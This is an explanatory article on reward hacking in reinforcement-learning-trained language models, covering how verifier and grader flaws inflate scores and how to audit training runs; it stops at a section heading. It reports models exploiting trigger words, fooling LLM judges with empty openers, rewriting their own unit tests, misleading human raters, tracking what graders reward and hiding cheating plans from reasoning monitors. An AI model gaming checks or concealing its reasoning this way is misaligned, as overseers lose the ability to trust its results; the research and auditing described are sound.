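# Reward hacking and whether benchmark gains from reinforcement learning show new capability in language models

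## What reinforcement learning changes in a model, and what a higher score can mean

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program produces some behaviour, receives a numerical score for it, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after the model has learned to write. They usually report the effect as a higher score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. It is hard to tell from a higher score what has changed, because several unrelated changes, some in the model and some only in the measurement, can raise it.

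### From pretraining to a benchmark score

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes how a language model generates text. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a function that takes those tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling procedure picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the function, often billions of them) to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this stage marks an answer right or wrong, so the model learns mathematics only to the extent that it helps predict text.

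The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning being studied. It may already have had further training after pretraining. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty released models with their bases, all of which already wrote out long reasoning before they answered.

Sampling picks tokens at random, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. Each complete response is called a rollout. A model may solve a given problem in three rollouts out of ten, so a first measure of whether it can solve the problem is the probability that a rollout succeeds. The usual benchmark score, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the problems.

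In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier marks each of the model's responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. Some extract the final answer and match it against a key. Others execute the response, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. A third group is language models that judge the response. RLVR is attractive because the reward costs little and needs no human marker, and many researchers also assumed that it would be hard to game.

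A benchmark also consists of a problem and a condition for success, but its problems must be relevant to the ability it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners test him only on Yuan vases, his results are evidence about that claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Psychologists call this kind of relevance construct validity, and a mathematics benchmark needs it just as much as the vase test does.

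### One training step

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek paired with such rewards for its model R1, and most open reasoning models have followed. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects their rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and gives each rollout an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

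(Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.)

If the verifier accepts only the first of four rollouts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the accepted rollout somewhat more probable in their context and the tokens of the rejected ones somewhat less probable, using a clipping rule to keep each update small. It then samples again from the changed model.

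Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe each token as an action and note that an outcome reward stays at zero until the last token. So if a muddled derivation happens to end in the right number, the update makes the muddled steps more likely as well as the correct answer.

When all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns only from problems that it currently solves on some attempts but not others. If the model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight will contain a success to learn from.

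What do many such steps add up to? Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, work out an idealised answer. Many recipes subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, with a weight $\beta$. If training reached the exact optimum of reward minus penalty, the new probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ would be

$$q^*(y|x) \propto p_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

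where $p_0$ is the base model's probability and $R$ the reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the proportions among the correct responses exactly as they were. Moving a problem from one success in a thousand to nine in ten takes a factor of about 9,000 in the odds, which a $\beta$ of 0.11 supplies. A response with zero probability keeps zero probability.

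The formula describes a limit and treats each prompt separately. In real training, all prompts share one set of parameters, so training on one problem can change the model's chance of solving another. Li and Liu do not assume that training reaches the optimum. Still, the formula shows that a large rise in score can come solely from changing the probabilities of responses the base model already produced.

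### Intended reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The intended reward is what the designer wants to reward, and the proxy reward is what the verifier actually rewards. They match only if the verifier never errs, and what counts as an error depends on what the designer intends. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer that rests on flawed steps. Accepting that answer is an error if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only a correct answer.

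Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the course, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The general problem, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

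*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) applies the term only when pursuing the proxy makes the system worse at the true objective. This stricter test suits someone worried about damage, but the looser definition is more useful for judging a benchmark gain, because an exploit can make the score misleading without changing the model's real ability.

The same mechanism operates in language models without any intention to cheat. GRPO updates the model using only rewards, so, as Gupta and Joshi put it, it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

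A faulty reward in training is different from a faulty score at test time. The verifier checks answers during training, while the benchmark is scored afterwards by a grader, which may be a different program with different weaknesses. If only the verifier has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, and the training reward will rise with little or no gain on the benchmark. If only the grader has a flaw, training gives the model no practice in exploiting it. A model may still exploit it by chance during the test, and the rate may differ between the models before and after reinforcement learning.

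A benchmark score can mislead when the training verifier and the evaluation grader share a defect. Gupta and Joshi report an audit that found a mathematics checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. A team that trains with this checker rewards sloppy arithmetic on large numbers. If the team also grades its benchmark with the checker, those wrong answers count as correct there too, and the training curve and the test score agree because they share the same error. Something similar happened with the boat race. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that points reflected racing, so the same flawed score was used to train the agent and to measure its success. This is why Gupta and Joshi want researchers to identify the evaluation grader separately from the training verifier.

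### Five sources of a higher score

The reported gain is the trained model's benchmark score minus the base model's, as first published or measured. It can come from one or more of five sources.

*Exploits* are reward hacking at test time. The trained model earns points without doing the task, either by exploiting a weakness in the grader or by using something it should not have access to.

*Scoring differences* arise when the two models are tested under different conditions. The prompt may suit one model better, the program that extracts the final answer may miss the base model's way of writing it, or one model may get more tokens or more attempts. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran widely cited models under matched conditions and found that several published gaps shrank a good deal or vanished.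 They also tracked how often models answered. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3 left 480 unanswered, while the reinforcement-trained R1 left 81. On the questions that both attempted, V3 was correct 27.5 percent of the time and R1 34.6 percent. A raw count of correct answers would have mixed this gain in accuracy with the effect of guessing more often.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Even contamination from pretraining, which affects the model both before and after reinforcement learning, can produce a gain, because reinforcement learning can make the model recall a partly memorized answer more reliably.

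The two remaining sources of a higher score are changes in how the model handles problems it has not memorised, when a sound grader marks its answers under equal conditions. *Elicitation* makes the model use an ability it already has, or use it more reliably. *Acquisition* gives it an ability that the base model did not have, under some stated definition of having one.

These distinctions are not always clear, as Yang's study shows. It compares models at fixed token budgets and splits the change in pass@1 into three parts, which he calls finishing (answering before the tokens run out), reliability (being right once finished) and reach (solving problems on which the base model finished eight attempts and got all eight wrong, minus the same count with the models swapped). At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82 percent of the change. That is a real improvement for someone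 who plans to run the model under such a limit, but mostly a scoring difference for someone who wants to know whether it reasons better, because the base model closed most of that gap when Yang gave it more tokens. With enough tokens, the gain was mainly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of his four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

That last figure matters because eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a base model cannot solve a problem. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 percent of them held up when he resampled or read the solutions. His rule is stricter in one respect, since he does not count a new success as reach if the base model ran out of tokens on any of its eight attempts.

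A single-attempt score cannot distinguish elicitation from acquisition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of accuracy rising from 30 to 60 percent. On a benchmark of 100 problems, that rise could happen in at least two ways. In the first, the base model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem, and training doubles that chance. In the second, the base model always solves the same 30 problems and never the other 70, and training adds 30 new ones. Both cases give the same single-attempt scores, so distinguishing them takes more attempts. With ten tries per problem, the base model solves about 97 problems in the first case and still solves 30 in the second.

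Zhai and colleagues think research funding should depend on what reinforcement learning does. If it adds abilities, better algorithms and better exploration are worth paying for. If it mainly makes existing abilities reliable, the base model limits what it can achieve, and the effort should go into pretraining.

### What would count as a new capability

The strict definition comes from the same paper. A problem is within a model's capability boundary if the model would solve it at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands that boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model would never solve, even with unlimited attempts.

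Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and so gives one to every finite text that the generation rules allow. With unlimited attempts, the base model would therefore eventually write a correct proof. Taken literally, the definition puts nearly every problem inside the boundary of nearly every model and leaves training nothing to add. The exceptions are technical, such as sampling settings that cut off the least likely tokens, or a length limit too short for any solution. In their own experiments on agents that search for information, Zhai and colleagues had to stop at 64 attempts per problem.

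In practice, researchers therefore say a model has a capability if it succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, or with a probability above a fixed threshold. Wu and colleagues call a problem accessible if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some small number $\epsilon$. If that chance is $s$, then $n$ independent attempts will include at least one success with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. Li and Liu use "accessible support" to mean what a model can practically produce with limited sampling and search.

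Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, set numerical thresholds for when a model can and cannot solve a problem. The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, its true probability is, with 95 percent confidence, below about $3/n$. For 128 failed attempts this bound is 0.023, and a problem with a success probability below it counts as one the model cannot solve. A problem counts as solvable if the probability is at least 0.125, which gives one expected success in eight attempts. Problems in between are "transitional".

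With a practical definition, the answer depends on the sampling budget. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, whether a study counts that problem as already within the model's reach depends largely on how many attempts the researchers sampled. *KARL* (2026), an account of training a search agent, uses 16 attempts, and other studies range from Yang's eight to several thousand.

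| Attempts per problem | Used by | Chance of seeing at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yang | 0.8% |
| 16 | *KARL* | 1.6% |
| 64 | Zhai and colleagues | 6% |
| 128 | Wang and colleagues | 12% |
| 2,048 | Wu and colleagues, graph colouring | 87% |
| 8,192 | Wu and colleagues, some mathematics sets | over 99.9% |

*KARL* argues that if training only sharpens the model, the best result out of many attempts should hardly change, but if training adds capabilities, the best result should improve at every number of attempts. The paper concludes that training added capabilities, partly because 37.2 percent of the training prompts that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts became at least partly solvable after a round of training. But a model with a 10 percent chance of solving a prompt on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts nearly one time in five, so the base model could probably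 already solve some of those prompts.

A very large sampling budget has the opposite weakness. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, warns that when there are few possible answers, enough attempts will hit the right one by chance. A correct answer among thousands of attempts may therefore be a guess, even if it comes with written working, and someone has to read the reasoning to check.

### From one in a thousand to nine in ten

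Suppose the measurements are sound, and training has raised a model's success rate on some kind of problem from one attempt in a thousand to nine in ten. Has the model gained a new capability, or has it become reliable at something it could already do?

Li and Liu would call a gain elicitation when the successful response was already in the tail of the base model's distribution and the reward moved weight onto it. They think people most easily misread this case as creation because the jump in the score can be large. Their test is whether the base model already produces the behaviour when it gets more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task reported by Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, but the base and trained models both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts per question. Anyone with a checker and enough computing time could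 have got those solutions from the base model. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities when search, tools or interaction with an environment bring in responses that ordinary sampling would not reach, but they don't think the use of reinforcement learning by itself shows whether a capability was created or elicited.

Wang and colleagues take the other side. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole solution succeeds with probability $0.3^5$, about 0.002. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70 percent, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, about 0.17. By their thresholds, the problem has gone from impossible to feasible, although the model has only become more reliable at each step. They grant that the model may have learned no new knowledge, but they say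 it has gained the ability to put together a chain of steps that used to fail.

The arithmetic is right, but whether a problem counts as "impossible" depends heavily on the choice of 128 attempts. A base model with a success rate of 0.0024 on a problem would still solve it at least once in 128 attempts about a quarter of the time, and almost always in 2,048 attempts. By Wu and colleagues' standard, the base model could already solve that problem.

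A better argument for calling the change a new capability rests on what people mean by "can". Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Nobody says that a person can play a sonata if they get through it once in a thousand attempts. Similarly, a thousand candidate answers with one correct among them are useless to someone who has no way to check them. On this account, training gave the model an ability that the base model lacked. But this conclusion depends heavily on what counts as trying. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and treat sampling settings and surrounding software as background conditions. If a different prompt or sampling method would have made the base model reliable, it is natural to say that it already had the ability but was run under the wrong conditions.

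The two camps could agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about whether to call the result a new capability. A claim that a model acquired a capability therefore means little without a stated budget, threshold and sampling settings.

Qu suggests asking what the base model was missing, rather than whether training added a new capability. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, training amplifies them. If it can carry out every step separately but almost never produces the whole solution, the obstacle is combining the steps. If it lacks some of the steps, it has to learn them, which it is unlikely to do from rewards for final answers alone. The boundaries between these categories are gradual, and a failed test of a single step may only mean that the test was badly designed. Finite sampling also cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small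 one. Qu classes both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 as cases of amplification, but stresses that they are very different to train on. In groups of eight rollouts, the more common solution appears in about five groups out of six. The rarer one appears in about one group out of 12,500, and GRPO cannot amplify it until it appears.

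## Checking whether the training reward was earned without doing the task

GRPO reinforces whatever answers the verifier accepts, so wrong answers that pass can become more common during training. The first thing to check about a reported gain is therefore whether the model earned its training reward by doing what the designer wanted.

### How random errors weaken the signal

A verifier can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses it rejects.

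Suppose a verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong responses and rejects 20 percent of correct ones. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. With a perfect verifier the difference would be 1, and here it is 0.7. In general the difference is

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward, so only the difference between correct and wrong responses matters, and the errors shrink the learning signal by the factor $J$.

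GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses is then $J/\sigma$. The same verifier errors shrink this gap more on hard problems. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the error rates above barely change $\sigma$, and the gap shrinks by about 30 percent. On a problem that it solves one time in ten, more than half of the accepted responses are wrong, $\sigma$ increases, and the gap shrinks by about 44 percent.

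From this gap they derive how the probability $p$ of a wrong response changes during training, in the simplest case of one good and one bad kind of response:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor besides $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong responses become rarer until they disappear. If $J$ is negative, they become more common until they replace the correct ones. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change.

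To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. The base model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the model trained with a clean verifier solved 20.8 percent. With $J$ at 0.7 it solved 18.6 percent, with $J$ at zero 13.4 percent, and with $J$ at −0.1 only 0.16 percent. At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did. A run with only false positives reached 14.6 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for a run with only false negatives.

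Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Their runs were too short to show that the endpoint stays the same, since the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Under their theory, the endpoint also depends on $J$ if there is a penalty for drifting from the base model. Some models tolerate far less noise than the formula would imply. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40 percent of the questions flipped, compared with 76 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and, according to the theory, learning should only slow down.

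### Errors that the model can trigger

The argument from $J$ assumes that the verifier's errors do not depend on what the response contains, so the model cannot make a false positive more likely. But suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and also any wrong response that contains a certain phrase, which occurs in 1 percent of the model's wrong responses. The false-positive rate is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, so the verifier looks excellent. Wrong responses with the phrase receive the same reward as correct ones, so training can make the phrase more common. If the model ends up using it in every response, the false-positive rate is 1 and $J$ is zero. The initial figures were measured on responses that the model no longer produces.

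Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with exploitable ones. They chose sums of several decimal numbers because a program can check those perfectly, then deliberately added faults to the checker. This let them measure both the faulty training reward and the true share of correct answers in every run. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps on problems that never repeated.

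Before training, the Qwen model solved 20.6 percent of the test problems on one attempt. Training with a perfect verifier raised that to 85.6 percent. With a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2 percent. But when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6 percent. With sixteen attempts per problem, it solved 4.0 percent, compared with 86.2 percent before training. When the accepted word was "Certainly", training stalled and the model finished at 64.3 percent.

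The two words had different effects because the model picked up a different habit with each. To earn the "Certainly" reward it opened with that word and then mostly worked the sum out correctly. To earn the "python" reward it wrote something resembling a program and then made up the program's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

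$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\right]$$

This is the average, over the responses that contain the trigger, of the advantage $A^*$ that each would receive from a perfect verifier. The value is positive if responses with the trigger are usually better than the others in their group. To see whether it predicts the outcome, they trained 51 further models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

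| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of the base model's responses containing it | Conditional advantage | Truly correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A phrase that tends to appear in bad work ruins the model if it is common, but usually disappears before it does damage if it is rare. A phrase that tends to appear in good work spreads along with that work, until the verifier accepts nearly everything and the model has little left to learn from.

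An exploit also has to earn reward reliably for a model to learn it. When the "python" fault took effect only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. A plausible reason is that the exploit then earned 0.5 on average, and solving the problems earns more once the model gets more than half of them right. A model also has to be able to find the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same fault was harmless.

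The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how good the trained model would be. In one variant, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side. The narrower verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the model trained with it was worse.

False negatives did much less damage, even when the model could learn to avoid them. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both improved at arithmetic after a delay.

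### Reward models, human raters and model judges

Researchers had measured the same effect earlier in learned reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a small one and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the large model's score with the curve

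$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and optimising beyond that point makes the responses worse.

Human raters can also be weak verifiers. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers that models produced before and after training on human feedback. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

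Language models now do much of this judging, and some of them accept responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the response and the correct answer, and only had to check whether the response matched the answer. The model being trained began to produce responses of fewer than 30 tokens. These were stock phrases that introduce a solution, with none following, and the judge kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26 percent of the outputs turned into one such phrase.

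Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses of this sort, some just a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, the Qwen judge from the failed run accepted them 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for its o1. Newer judges may do better. Testing the Qwen judge only on ordinary responses would not have revealed the problem, because it agreed closely with human markers on 500 of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

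They also trained a smaller judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as invalid, which cut the average rate to 0.1 percent. The test used fixed phrases, though, and a model in training can keep searching for new ones. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers hardened judges against known tricks, but a further search found new tricks that fooled the judges on 8.75 to 31 percent of wrong answers.

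### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

A persistent flaw does not always lead to a collapse. Programming problems often come with only a few tests, so wrong programs can pass them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training. The experiment used MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version with about a hundred additional tests per task. Zhang trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, twice on the same 250 tasks with the same settings. One run was rewarded using the original tests and the other using the additional ones. Zhang repeated the pair with five random seeds, and fixed the main comparison and its margin in advance.

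The run with the weak tests collected 8.37 points more training reward than the run with the stronger tests. On 292 problems kept out of training, the run with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Both runs beat the base model by roughly two to three points on the held-out MBPP problems. The weak tests inflated the training reward without measurably changing what the model learned. If anything, the comparison favoured the stronger tests, because Zhang also marked the held-out problems with tests of that kind.

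The wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training, even in later runs twice as long on two other models. Zhang attributes this to the lack of a single trick for training to amplify. On one task, the 55 rewarded programs that Zhang confirmed were wrong all differed from one another, and the untrained models were already making the same kinds of mistake. A wrong program that passes also earns the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO does not favor it when both appear in a group. Every accepted response was wrong in only about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted response.

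Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short tasks, and a stronger model might find shortcuts that work across many tasks. But exploits also failed to spread in another set-up. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. A separate experiment fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. Without being asked to cheat, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent.

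A check that takes little compute can at least show, before training, which tasks are likely to reward wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count closely predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks flagged by the check, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest.

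### Exploits that fail at first and then return

In the experiments described so far, the model could change only its answer. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems and also let them overwrite the function that tested their code. No prompt suggested doing this. Most of the reward came from passing all the tests.

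Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but this mostly failed at first because their own programs could not pass the new tests. From about step 10 they turned to solving the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and this soon became their main behavior. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. By the end, Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests on 99.9 percent of test problems when it could, and solved 1.2 percent of the problems when it could not tamper with them.

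The return to tampering seems to depend on how much reward the models get from honest work. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to tampering, although Llama-3.2-3B still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. Someone who checked these runs only around step 20 would have seen the tampering decline and might have concluded that it had gone away without intervention.

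### When the model tracks what the grader wants

A model can also learn a more general strategy than a single exploit, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intent. To tell these two kinds of model apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one thing and a developer that prefers the opposite, and the other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each leaning toward what its grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

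They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. On choices of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to choose what the grader rewards also grew during training, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards what the grader rewards from 33 to 86 percentage points.

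As a side effect of the method, both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies largely corrects for this, but the promise result still comes from two versions of one training run.

Reading a model's written reasoning catches some of this behaviour, but not all of it. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to provoke the behaviour, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39 to 42 percent. Penalising what a model writes can make its reasoning even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to hide those plans and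 went on cheating.

### How to check a training run

The check needs a second measure of success that the team trusts more than the verifier and keeps entirely out of training. For programs, this can be a much larger set of tests. For written answers, it can be a careful human grader or a different, stronger judge. Ideally, the team also avoids using this measure to choose which version of the model to publish, because that would favor versions that benefit from the measure's mistakes.

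The team should apply the second measure to the same rollouts that the verifier scored, and plot both results against training steps. It should also plot the second measure on problems kept out of training. If the two measures agree on the training problems but the score on new problems does not rise, the model may have memorised its training problems, which is a different fault from reward hacking. A training reward published without the second measure is weak evidence that the model got better at the task.

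| Pattern | Reward from the verifier | Trusted measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap | Too high by a similar amount throughout | Rises as it would with a better verifier | Zhang's weak tests |
| Plateau | Climbs close to its maximum | Rises, then stalls | "Certainly" in Egashira and colleagues |
| Divergence | Keeps rising or stays high | Falls | "python" in the same experiments |
| Rebound | Low while exploits fail, then jumps | Stays low | Wu and Tang's rewritten tests |

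The training reward and the trusted measure may level off together because the model has learned all it can from its training problems. A reward near its maximum is a reason to suspect reward hacking if the trusted measure has stalled well below it.

The curves show that something is wrong but don't measure how often the verifier errs, so the team should also measure $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ on the model's own outputs, once early and once late in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend this because almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, while a model's outputs change during training. In one study they cite, the share of a weak judge's newly credited points that were wrongly awarded grew from 39 to 65 percent during training.

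Estimating $\rho^+$ from only the responses that the verifier accepted can hide a problem. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong responses and all correct ones. When the model is right 20 percent of the time, about 29 percent of the accepted responses are wrong. When it is right 80 percent of the time, only about 2 percent are. This share falls because the model gives fewer wrong responses, even though the verifier has not improved. Zhang saw a decline of this kind in one model and traced it to the rising number of correct programs. It is safer to mark a random sample of all responses, including rejected ones, and calculate each rate separately.

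A low early rate is no guarantee either, as the one-sided near misses showed. If the verifier is a language model, the team should also test it with deliberately empty or evasive responses, because ordinary answers would not have exposed the flaw in Zhao's judge.

The last check is to read samples, especially responses that the verifier accepted and the trusted measure rejected, along with a random selection of the rest. Warning signs include a sudden drop in length, the same opening in nearly every response, reasoning that does not lead to the answer, and changes to files that are not part of the task. Reading also helps distinguish exploits from unintentional errors. EleutherAI's researchers plotted the gap between a secure verifier and an exploitable one, and found that many of the apparent exploits were ordinary bugs that weak tests had missed.

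The trusted measure can also be wrong. When Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests, only about 48 percent were actually wrong. An earlier version of the marking rules had put that figure at 69 percent. Most of the other programs had failed because of problems such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that fooled the stronger, supposedly reliable judge as well as the weaker one.

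If the curves separate, the team can repair the verifier or use the trusted measure in training. Egashira and colleagues tried the second option by using a perfect verifier for the reward on some steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but learned to do correct work alongside it. Once a measure has supplied rewards, it is also no longer independent evidence, so the team needs another one to check the new run.

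## Checking whether the model cheated on the test

A model that earned its training reward honestly can still cheat on the benchmark. The risk is greatest for agents, models that run commands, edit files and sometimes search the web over many steps before they submit a result. An agent can often reach the test files or a published solution, and the grader usually checks only what the agent submits. Evaluators look for cheating by auditing transcripts (full records of the agent's actions), setting tasks that nobody can solve honestly, and running stronger tests on work that has already passed.

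### What counts as cheating

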